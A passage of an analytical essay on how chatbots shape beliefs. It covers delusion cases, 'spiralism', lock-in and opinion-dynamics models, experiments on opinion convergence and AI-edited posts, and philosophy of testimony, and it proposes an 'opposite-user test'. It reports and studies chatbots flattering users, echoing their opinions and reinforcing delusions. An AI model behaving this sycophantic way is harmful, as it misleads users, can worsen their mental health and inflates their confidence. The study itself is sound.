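Other counts have no denominator. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues analysed 20 cases from media reports. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whose psychiatric notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health, through delusions or in other ways. In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions, addiction and suicide. The US Federal Trade Commission has received seven complaints that chatbots caused or worsened delusions or paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. These numbers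 show that people report such harm, but they depend on who goes to a journalist, a lawyer or a doctor.

All the frequency estimates suggest that severe cases affect a very small share of users, but that can still be a large number of people when chatbots have more than a billion users. If OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent applied to 1.2 billion users, 840,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It is not known how many of them a chatbot has made worse.

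### Similar beliefs among many users

Delusions usually differ from person to person because people build them from their own lives. But in 2025, many people who didn't know each other began posting very similar material online, often written with a chatbot. They claimed that the chatbot had awakened, that they shared a mission with it, and that spirals and "recursion" had deep meaning. Observers called this spiralism. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* mentions users who report broadly similar "spiritual awakening" experiences, which doctors don't regard as mental illness but which can still be profound and destabilizing.

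The similarity may come partly from the models. Thousands of people who ask the same version of ChatGPT whether it is conscious will get related answers, in the same style and with the same recurring images. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, often drifted into discussing consciousness and spiritual unity. No user was steering them, so that tendency must have come from the models.

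People also spread the material themselves. Adele Lopez, who collected many of these posts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), describes "seeds", blocks of text that others can paste into their own chatbot to produce a similar character. One participant studied by Moore and colleagues did something similar alone. The chatbot wrote a ritual message to preserve its personality, and the user kept refining it and pasting it into new conversations. The chatbot then told the user that the message had given rise to a form of consciousness.

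Some of the people who posted such texts may have been playing a game, writing fiction or enjoying the company rather than expressing a belief, and nobody has established how many held the beliefs firmly enough to count as deluded. But spiralism suggests that the same chatbot can lead separate users towards the same unusual ideas.

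## Whether many users come to think alike

Most users ask chatbots more ordinary questions than the people who posted about spiralism did. On those questions, a chatbot could make users' opinions more alike by giving everybody the same view, or more varied by agreeing with each person.

Suppose five neighbours rate the danger of household mould from 0 to 10, and each discusses it with a chatbot for a month. In the "common voice" case, the chatbot tells them all the danger is a 6, and each person's rating moves halfway to 6. In the "private mirrors" case, the chatbot agrees with each person, and everyone who already leans one way moves a little further in that direction.

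| Neighbour | Before | After a common voice | After private mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Average gap between two neighbours | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |

A chatbot that gives everyone the same view halves the average gap between the neighbours' ratings, while chatbots that mirror each user's own view widen it by 30 per cent. If the mirroring chatbots raised everyone's confidence from 60 to 90 per cent without changing their ratings, the gap would stay at 4, but each neighbour would be harder to persuade.

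Real chatbots sometimes adapt to each user's views and sometimes tell everyone the same thing. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, the chatbot accounted for most of the change in position. But ChatGPT told scripted characters of almost every political identity that vaccines do not do more harm than good. Users' beliefs may therefore become more alike mainly on questions where chatbots keep to their position.

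Users whose chatbots reflect their own views back to them could still come to give the same reasons for those views. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares human contributions to published debates with essays on the same questions by five leading models from different companies. In debates from the *New York Times*, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Asking the models for more variety only partly closed the gap. Neighbours D and E might therefore defend their different ratings with the same two arguments, though the comparison covers only what models write, not whether readers adopt their arguments.

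### A chatbot that learns from its users

Unlike the opinion in the example, a real chatbot's opinions can come from its users, because companies train new versions partly on what people write and which replies they prefer. The chatbot can then pass those opinions back to users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether this loop could cause lock-in, in which a belief becomes so entrenched in a group that new evidence no longer changes it.

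In their model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how dangerous the mould really is. Each user regularly makes a fresh check, which is right on average but contains random error. The chatbot combines all the users' current estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. Each user then combines the chatbot's estimate with their own checks and shares the result with the chatbot, and the process repeats.

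Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already includes their opinions. Each user therefore counts their own opinion twice and becomes too certain. The chatbot learns that excess certainty and passes it on to everyone else, who count it again.

How far this goes depends on trust, which in this model is a number for how much weight one side gives the other's certainty. A user with a trust level of 0 ignores the chatbot, and one with a level of 0.5 treats its estimate as half as much evidence as its certainty implies. At 1 the user takes the chatbot's certainty at face value, and above 1 the user gives it extra weight. The chatbot also has a trust level for its users, which represents how strongly its training follows their opinions.

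Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in happens if

(N − 1) × (chatbot's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the chatbot) > 1,

where N counts the chatbot and its users, so N − 1 is the number of users. The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it travels from the users to the chatbot and back. To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that a single user makes one check and never makes another. The table gives the amount of evidence he believes he has, measured in checks.

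| Growth factor | At the start | After 1 round trip | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Grows at a steady rate |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | Grows faster and faster |

With a factor of 0.5, the user overrates his one check, but a few new ones would soon outweigh it. With a factor of 2, the weight of the old evidence roughly doubles on every trip. New checks are amplified too, but the earliest ones have been multiplied the most, so they determine what he concludes. With a factor of exactly 1, the model's users still approach the truth but are overconfident along the way.

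For 100 users, N is 101, and the condition holds if both trust levels exceed 0.1. The chatbot and its users could each discount almost 90% of what the other side claims to know and still lock in. For one user, N is 2, so the two trust levels must multiply to more than 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. For example, if a user gives the chatbot's estimate twice its face value and the chatbot gives the user's estimate 0.6 of its face value, the product is 1.2, which passes the threshold.

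Qiu and colleagues argue that personalized chatbots would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that the small ones require far more trust, but some of the people who became deluded seem to have trusted a chatbot more than their own judgement.

The low threshold for large groups also depends on how the chatbot combines its users' views. The model treats 100 people who agree as 100 separate sources. If the chatbot averaged their views, giving each user a hundredth of the weight, the number of users would no longer affect the threshold. Lock-in would then require users to trust the chatbot above face value. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. They don't estimate either trust level for a real chatbot.

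In the proof, "false" also means only "not exactly right". Above the threshold, the group never settles on the exact answer, but the theorem doesn't specify how far off it will be. With 100 users and a growth factor of 1.1, the equations imply that the final estimate depends on the first few thousand checks, and its error is typically only about a fiftieth of the error in a single check. A lone user with a factor of 4 does worse because his final belief depends on a handful of early checks.

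A large group has this protection only if its members' errors are independent. If all 100 users read the same alarming article in the first week, their errors won't cancel out, and the loop will preserve the article's mistake. Below the threshold, continued sound checks eventually correct such a mistake, but above it they can't unless users stop counting the chatbot's repetition of their views as new evidence.

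### How quickly the chatbot retrains

The speed of the loop matters too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends DeGroot's averaging model with an AI that trains on the population's opinions and reports back a combined view. Each person starts with one piece of private information and after that only averages the opinions of the AI and the people they listen to. Everyone always ends up with the same opinion, so the model can't show lasting disagreement. The paper measures how far that shared opinion is from a plain average of what everyone knew at the start.

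Suppose a society has a large and a small community, and people in each listen mostly to one another. The large community's information already counts for too much, because its members keep repeating it among themselves. An AI that retrains quickly learns this imbalance and passes it back to both communities. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if retraining is fast enough, no way of weighting the training data reliably helps across the range of societies where the AI might be used. Slower retraining allows weightings that do help reliably.

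Giving the small community extra weight helps if the communities mix to some extent, but it can overcorrect if they hardly mix at all. Having several AIs, each trained on one community or one subject, reliably helps in the model. Replacing them with a single AI for everybody makes people worse informed about at least one subject. In practice, having several companies may not help in this way, because their AIs made such similar arguments in *Argument Collapse*.

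### Looking for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played members of the public, with opinions taken from a debating forum, and another copy played an authority that could read all their opinions. In each round, the authority broadcast a summary, and the other copies, which had been told how far to trust it, revised their views. The simulations covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations.

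In all four, the group converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly packed around 0.9 after 200 rounds. An authority that only averaged everyone's opinion would have kept the group near the middle, so the model's own leanings or its way of summarizing must have helped move opinions towards one end. Similarly, a constant pull towards one opinion improved predictions in the simulations by Probine and colleagues.

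Real people probably would not behave this way. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares 391 people with simulated versions of them, played by language models and given the same starting opinions and personality scores. After reading three comments from others, the real participants hardly changed as a group and became slightly more balanced on average. The simulated versions did not reproduce these changes well, so 100 copies of one small model can illustrate the loop but can't predict whether, or how fast, a population would converge.

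Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas branching into specific ones. They then scored the variety of concepts in users' messages from 0, if the concepts are identical, to 1, if they are unrelated. The main analysis covers only value-laden concepts, the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

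Over the year, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. If chatbot use in general narrowed what people think about, variety should have fallen in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, but doubt this explains the difference on value-laden subjects.

The evidence around model updates is more consistent. The data cover three updates, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5, and on the main measure the trend in variety bent downwards at each. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of an update suggests that the new version caused it. For the later GPT-3.5 update, however, other measures of variety gave unclear results, and one pointed upwards.

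The researchers then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to rule out that an update had simply attracted different people. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't (p = 0.07). The measures also overlap a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent measures would be.

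Even a firm result wouldn't show whether users' opinions had become more alike. Someone who argues for abortion rights and someone who argues against them both contribute the concept of abortion, so the score could stay the same while chatbots that echoed each person's views made both more entrenched. The bends also don't show that users and chatbots influence each other in a loop, because a new version that steered people towards fewer subjects would produce the same pattern even if it had learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and write that they aren't certain why the drops occur. They suggest that companies run randomized tests, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies.

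### Whether opinions converge after a conversation

Experiments that record opinions before and after a conversation can directly measure how much those opinions vary. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 and then talked to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier "deliberative polls", in which citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups.

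Opinions spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations, rather than converging as they should have if the chatbots had pushed everyone toward the same views. Their standard deviation rose by 0.11 on questions about American politics and by 0.10 on questions about AI, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank by 0.31 points in the polls, but did not measurably change after the chatbot conversations.

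The rise is weak evidence for private mirrors, because the difference between it and the change in the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But the result is evidence against users quickly coming to think alike. The chatbots also changed the average opinion on each proposal, often in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, and the six models had very similar effects. These findings are compatible, because a whole population can shift towards a proposal without its members' opinions becoming more alike.

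The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann seems to show the opposite, because an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap between the two groups' averages shrank significantly in 10 of the 30 decisions and grew significantly in one. Under their lenient standard for significance, chance alone would produce one or two such reductions. But the gap between averages can shrink even if people within each group become more varied. The decisions were also mostly unfamiliar, whereas many Americans already had views on the policies that Hewitt and colleagues asked about.

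Deliberate persuasion can have a larger effect. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that AI persuasion cut polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points and that the effect lasted for a month. A designer could also use AI persuasion for harmful purposes. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes research at Cornell University with bots that leaned left on the death penalty and right on fracking. Participants' views shifted toward those of the bots, and warning people about the bias did not prevent this. If millions of people used the same biased chatbot, their views could all shift in the same direction, though the article doesn't report whether participants' opinions became less varied.

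### Similar essays and similar beliefs

Much of the evidence that AI makes people alike concerns their writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of these used it lightly or not at all, and the others had it write much of the text.

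A language model then judged which side, if any, each essay took. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. That is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 100 essays had been neutral without AI, about 34 would have been neutral with heavy use. Heavy users' essays also resembled one another closely in meaning, while light users' essays were about as varied as those written without AI.

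The results don't show that the heavy users became neutral, because nobody asked them afterwards what they thought about money and happiness. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than other participants did, which suggests that the essays did not fully reflect their own thinking, but they were about as satisfied with them. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

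A second test avoids that problem by using essays on self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger ones that mostly went in the same direction. The models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar. Because the students had no part in the models' revisions, the test shows that a model's editing can misrepresent a writer, but not that it changes the writer's mind.

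Writing can also become uniform in some ways and not in others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a conference on human-computer interaction, cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) measured students' essays rather than their thinking. Essays written with AI became more alike in structure, but different instructions to the same model could make them more varied instead.

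Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites the rise in neutral essays as evidence that prolonged exposure to models homogenizes the expression of opinion, although each participant had written only one essay. It also makes a sounder theoretical point, that personalized models could leave people without shared facts, while models trained on everyone's combined preferences could suppress minority views. An opinion paper by Sourati, Dehghani and colleagues, which Grimmett summarized for the University of Southern California in March 2026, goes further and argues that chatbots are standardizing how people think as well as how they write. That may be right, but the essay experiments can't establish it.

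Uniform writing could still lead to uniform beliefs. People may come to believe what they present as their own writing, and earlier experiments found that writing with an opinionated model can shift the opinions people express. Other people also read the text, and they can't tell what the author would have written without the model.

### AI as a go-between

Social networks have offered users AI tools that rewrite their own posts or explain other people's. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested how such tools affect the opinions a text expresses. They gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

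Models from all five families the researchers tested introduced a slant, and it was similar across companies. One of Google's models, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and gun control and less favourable to atheism. The researchers kept only edits that stayed on the writer's original side, since few people would publish a post that contradicts them. Each edit therefore changed only how strongly the post supported that side, and a user could easily approve it without noticing the change.

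To estimate the long-term effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues added the AI to Friedkin and Johnsen's averaging model with stubbornness, so that people hear each other's opinions only after the AI has edited them. Suppose the average opinion is 0.40 and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. The edited posts then average 0.44, so the AI's one-off bias is 0.04. Readers adjust to the edited posts and write new ones, which the AI edits again.

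| Weight on original opinion | Average opinion in the long run | Shift compared with the one-off bias |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.6 times |
| 30% | 0.48 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 0.59 | 4.7 times |

These figures follow from the paper's formula for a network in which everyone is equally stubborn, has the same total influence and uses the AI. The AI has the same effect as an extra friend, shared by all users, whose opinion never changes. If people are stubborn enough, the long-run shift is smaller than the edit.

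The researchers also ran simulations on part of Twitter's real follower network, with about 80,000 users. When 60 per cent of them used the AI, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That initial bias was small, so the multiple can make the shift sound larger than it was. The users' starting opinions and stubbornness were simulated, and the study did not observe any real person changing their mind.

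A platform can influence the slant of a chatbot's answers with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to recreate its "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to posts. They tested it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. For posts in favour, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10 per cent opposed it. For posts against, most claims supported the writer's side and 4 per cent opposed it. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed an instruction that included the phrase "challenging mainstream narratives".

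### Private mirrors in a social network

People whose chatbots reinforce their views also talk to each other, and their friends can correct them or share their mistakes. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates a network in which each person's chatbot reinforces whatever they already lean towards, while each person also drifts towards the opinions of their contacts. Without intervention, the network settles into a shared false belief. In this model, chatbots that reinforce individual leanings can lead people to think alike, because social pressure evens out the differences that the chatbots would preserve.

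However, the model's default settings tilt undecided people towards the false belief, so much of its apparent result is built in. The researchers then add a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth and ignore everyone else's opinion, and the network eventually returns to the truth. That is also partly built in, since the teachers grow more certain without limit. The result on timing is more informative. If the teachers start out sufficiently misinformed, a few very well-connected ones who learn quickly bring the network back to the truth sooner than a larger number who learn slowly.

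In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played both the people and the chatbot. A neutral chatbot changed the average opinion by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar people and by 0.07 points in mixed groups. They think that like-minded groups drift towards extremes and that the neutral chatbot restrains them. The changes are small, and the study, like the simulations by Qiu and colleagues, involved no real people.

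A little evidence from real people suggests that chatbots that reinforce users' views affect their later conversations with others. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, participants talked to a chatbot and then discussed the same topic with another person. Agreeable expressions were more common among those whose chatbot had reinforced their views (49 per cent) than among those whose chatbot had opposed them (31 per cent), but disagreeable expressions were not less common. If people who are used to agreement also agree more readily with each other, chatbots that reinforce their views could make friends more alike while leaving separate circles of friends as different as before.

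### Groups with AI members

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put AI participants into groups of people. Each group had 24 members, who spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners. After each round, they saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. Nobody knew which partners were AI. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the members' final descriptions were in meaning.

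| AI members out of 24 | Consensus in the last round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

In groups with three AI members, the AI members adapted to the people and helped the group agree. Groups with 8 or 12 AI members had two competing ways of describing the shape and agreed less. Groups with 18 reached consensus again, but they adopted the AI members' way of describing it. Groups with three AI members tended to describe the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while groups with 18 listed triangles and squares.

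The AI members started with an advantage because they were copies of one model and described the shape similarly from the first round. They also changed their descriptions less than the people did. With a weaker model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent, groups with eight AI members reached a consensus of 0.73 instead of 0.53. An AI's influence on a group may therefore depend on its consistency as well as on how many of the members are copies of it.

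The game asked people to describe a shape rather than give an opinion, and it rewarded them for matching their partners. Someone who would write "triangle" to score points might not give up a view on abortion as easily. Participants' answers also suggest that they conformed without being convinced. People in groups with 18 AI members were more willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, while people in the other groups were less willing. But people in the groups with 18 AI members agreed less with their group's final description than people in groups with three did.

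## When a chatbot should change its answer and when it should hold it

In the shape-describing game, AI members that kept to their own description could shift a whole group of people towards it. A chatbot that adapts to each person avoids this, but the person then learns very little from its agreement.

### What agreement is worth

The man with the mould tells a chatbot that the mould is making him ill, and the chatbot agrees. Arguably, its agreement gives him no reason to be surer than before.

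1. Agreement supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false.
2. A chatbot that follows the user's opinion would have agreed either way.
3. Its agreement therefore doesn't support the claim.

The weight a user should give a chatbot's agreement depends on how much likelier the chatbot is to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. The first premise need not require that the chatbot would certainly have withheld its agreement from a false claim, since even a good doctor sometimes confirms a wrong guess. Suppose an independent chatbot agrees with 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. By Bayes' rule, its agreement triples the odds, so someone who was 50 per cent sure should become 75 per cent sure.

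The second premise describes an extreme, because real chatbots follow the user in some replies and not in others. The table shows how sure the same person should be after one reply from a chatbot that follows the user some of the time and otherwise judges independently.

| Share of replies that follow the user | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 12.5% |
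| 50% | 59% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 53% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 50% | Never happens |

A sycophantic chatbot rarely objects, but users should take its objections as seriously as those of an independent chatbot, because a reply that merely follows the user never disagrees. The harm comes from treating every agreement as if it came from an independent chatbot, as people may do when they rate agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

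All this concerns the chatbot's verdict, not the reasons it gives. A real study of mould and asthma is evidence regardless of why the chatbot mentioned it, but the man still can't tell which studies it left out.

### Testimony and disagreement

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) gives a more exact account, calling a guru's follower a "non-discriminating reflector" if the follower would repeat the guru's opinion whether or not it was true. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A chatbot that only follows the user is this kind of follower, so its agreement gives the user no new evidence.

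Jennifer Lackey objects in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that few people follow another person's opinion blindly. They may still watch for signs that the person is unreliable, and if they do, their agreement is some evidence that the opinion is right. A chatbot that accepts most of what users tell it but rejects the wildest claims is this kind of follower. Its agreement shows only that a claim isn't among the wildest, though the user may take it to mean much more.

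David Hume thought people need evidence that a source is reliable before believing it, while Thomas Reid thought they may trust a source until they have a reason not to. For chatbots, the two views lead to much the same advice. Experiments have shown that many chatbots lean towards the user's opinion, which is a reason not to trust their agreement by default.

Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask what people should do when someone equally competent reaches a different answer. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less sure, while Thomas Kelly argues that whoever did the sum correctly has better reasons and needn't lose as much confidence. Both arguments assume that each friend did the sum. If one had just agreed with the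 other's answer, that agreement would be no evidence that the answer was right.

Suppose a chatbot adds up a bill and gets 43, but the user insists on 45. On Christensen's view, the chatbot should give way only as far as the user's reliability at such sums warrants, and it has to judge that reliability without using the disputed answer. It usually has little information about the user's record, but it can and should redo the sum. If the user repeats 45 without adding up the bill again, the repetition is not new evidence.

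### The opposite-user test

These arguments suggest testing whether the chatbot would give the same assessment to a user who offered the same evidence but held the opposite view. If it would not, the user's opinion has influenced the answer.

The man with the mould can try this himself. He opens a new conversation with memory switched off, describes the same flat and symptoms, and writes that he thinks the mould is harmless. Because answers vary by chance, it is better to try each version a few times. Törnberg and Schimmel ran a version of this test when they changed only the user's stated politics. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to fairness in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In an example from the October 2025 version, which the company has since replaced, a user submits the same geometry proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under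 the name Maria, and the chatbot should give both the same mark (OpenAI, 2025).

The test applies to the assessment, not the wording. A chatbot can reply more gently to a frightened man than to his sceptical sister, provided that both come away with the same estimate of the danger. A chatbot can also pass the test and still be wrong, for example by telling everybody that the mould is deadly.

### Six hard cases

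A user's opinion is sometimes evidence in itself, because experienced people notice things they can't put into words. Suppose two plumbers, each with thirty years' experience, give the same harmless-sounding description of a pipe, but one expects it to burst and the other expects it to hold. A sensible adviser would answer them differently. The test therefore has to count such a judgement as part of the evidence and require that it carries the same weight in either direction. The chatbot should also tell the plumber who expects a burst that the description alone suggests a low risk, and that her experience is a separate reason to worry more. Otherwise she will hear her own judgement repeated and may count it twice. The chatbot would still need some other way to establish whether she really is a plumber.

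If one user submits a new theory of gravity and a critic submits the same manuscript hoping to see it refuted, a chatbot should give both the same list of errors and the same account of what the theory predicts. But a chatbot learns mostly from accepted science, so it would also doubt a correct new theory, much as most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 theory of drifting continents until the 1960s. Still, far more new theories fail than succeed, so the chatbot can tell the user that the theory is probably wrong and name a measurement that would show otherwise. It has no grounds for calling the theory important before anyone has checked it.

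Chatbots seem to defer most to users' religious convictions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 Anthropic analysis quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Agreement is harder to judge on religion than elsewhere. A Catholic who asks what Lent requires should get a Catholic answer, but so should an atheist, so that answer passes the test. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, likewise distinguishes explaining a teaching from endorsing it. Believer and atheist should also both hear that prayer can't replace insulin. The test is hard to apply to whether God exists, because the two users disagree about what would count as evidence, so it is unclear what it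 would mean for them to offer the same evidence.

In a private quarrel, a chatbot hears only one side. A woman who refused to help her brother move house might ask whether she was wrong. If her brother asked instead, he would describe the events differently. A chatbot that would give both the same verdict on the same facts could still side with whichever of them wrote to it, because that person supplied the facts. It can tell the woman that its judgement depends on her account, and ask what her brother would add.

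Suppose a grieving man asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier, and the honest answer is "possibly". A chatbot shouldn't tell him that nothing could have saved her, but it can begin with the fact that he didn't know then what he knows now, instead of with survival rates. The test limits what the chatbot may assert but doesn't settle what it should bring up, and leaving something out can also mislead. In the 2025 version, OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying, and warns against unrealistic reassurance. If the man asks again, the chatbot should tell him that she might have lived.

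The test is hardest to apply when the user may be deluded. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to affirm such a person's emotional experience without affirming or escalating the ungrounded belief. In one example, a user writes that television newscasters can read the user's thoughts. In the approved reply, the chatbot says the user seems to have noticed a strong link, adds that minds can find patterns in coincidences, and asks about times when the broadcast didn't match the user's thoughts. OpenAI considers that reply inadequate if the user is distressed and wants to know why the newscasters are doing this. The chatbot should then say that such experiences can be a symptom of stress and suggest talking to a clinician or a trusted person.

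The first of those replies arguably fails the opposite-user test. If a user had instead written that his brother believed this and that it was nonsense, the chatbot would presumably have told him that newscasters can't read minds. One defense of the softer reply is that a flat denial might drive a deluded person away. But the chatbot is then withholding its assessment for the person's own good, and the person could take its opening remark about a strong link as confirmation.

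### Bending to each user or giving everyone the same answer

A chatbot that passes the test gives the same assessment to everyone who brings the same evidence. On most public questions, people bring hardly any evidence of their own, so millions of them would hear the same assessment, including any mistakes in it. Two friends who both got their view from the chatbot could not confirm it for each other, because they would be relying on the same source. But a chatbot that yields to users' opinions can harden each person's opinion separately.

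Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and that each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that they all adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each person is now right more often, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their votes are less independent to begin with, and the majority loses less accuracy when they all follow the chatbot. Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) recognizes this risk, noting that all copies of a model share the same weights, so its mistakes recur and compound.

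A chatbot can ignore users' opinions and still respond to their evidence, which makes the dilemma less severe. For example, a user who reports a poor lung test result should get a different answer about mould from a user who reports a normal one. The dilemma remains for questions on which users offer only opinions, such as how many immigrants a country should admit.

One proposal is to treat factual and moral questions differently, which was roughly OpenAI's approach in 2025. On factual questions, the chatbot should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should give context without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. But people seldom argue about purely factual or purely moral questions. Whether the mould justifies moving house depends on the medical evidence and also on how much the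 man cares about money and peace of mind. Somebody also has to decide which moral questions are settled, and at present the company decides for all its users.

A chatbot could instead present the strongest case for each of several views. OpenAI asks for this in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, with more attention given to views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. Those two standards can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence behind it. It is also unclear how much variety this approach would preserve, since the models in *Argument Collapse* tended to repeat one another's arguments. Someone who has to sign a lease by Friday may also want a recommendation rather than a survey of arguments.

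By asking questions before it answers, a chatbot can learn what only the user knows, so different users can get different answers for good reasons. But if it begins by asking what the user thinks, it may follow that opinion. It would do better to ask what he has observed and suggest that he write down his own estimate without sending it. He then has an opinion before he reads the chatbot's, which also helps to keep users' opinions varied. Questions can steer people too, however, and a user with a simple question, such as whether to throw out a mouldy mattress, will soon tire of answering them.

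### Objections to a chatbot that holds firm

Chatbots make mistakes and have slants, so one that holds its position will sometimes hold it against a user who is right. It therefore has good reason to state its uncertainty, give sources that people can check and change its answer when they find an error. Following the user's opinion would correct the chatbot only when the user happens to be right, and would make things worse otherwise. Errors that every user sees are also easier to catch. If a chatbot tells everyone the same false thing about mould, a doctor will eventually notice, but nobody else may see an error tailored to one user. The case for holding firm is weaker in politics, where nobody can look up the right answer and a firm chatbot would spread its slant.

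Another objection is that correcting adults is paternalistic. Philosophers generally define paternalism as interfering with people's choices for their own good and without their consent. By that definition, an unwelcome assessment isn't paternalistic, because the man can read it and still move house. Hiding the assessment to protect his feelings comes closer to paternalism. But a chatbot does put pressure on him if it returns to the subject in every reply, or won't help him write to his landlord until he concedes the point.

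OpenAI addresses this in the current Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes one of its examples. A user who once asked the chatbot not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering the cake without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give it too much weight, so the chatbot should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. OpenAI also tells its models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Few people would object to a short question about cake, but it is harder to know how often a chatbot should raise its doubts with a man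 who is about to give up his flat.

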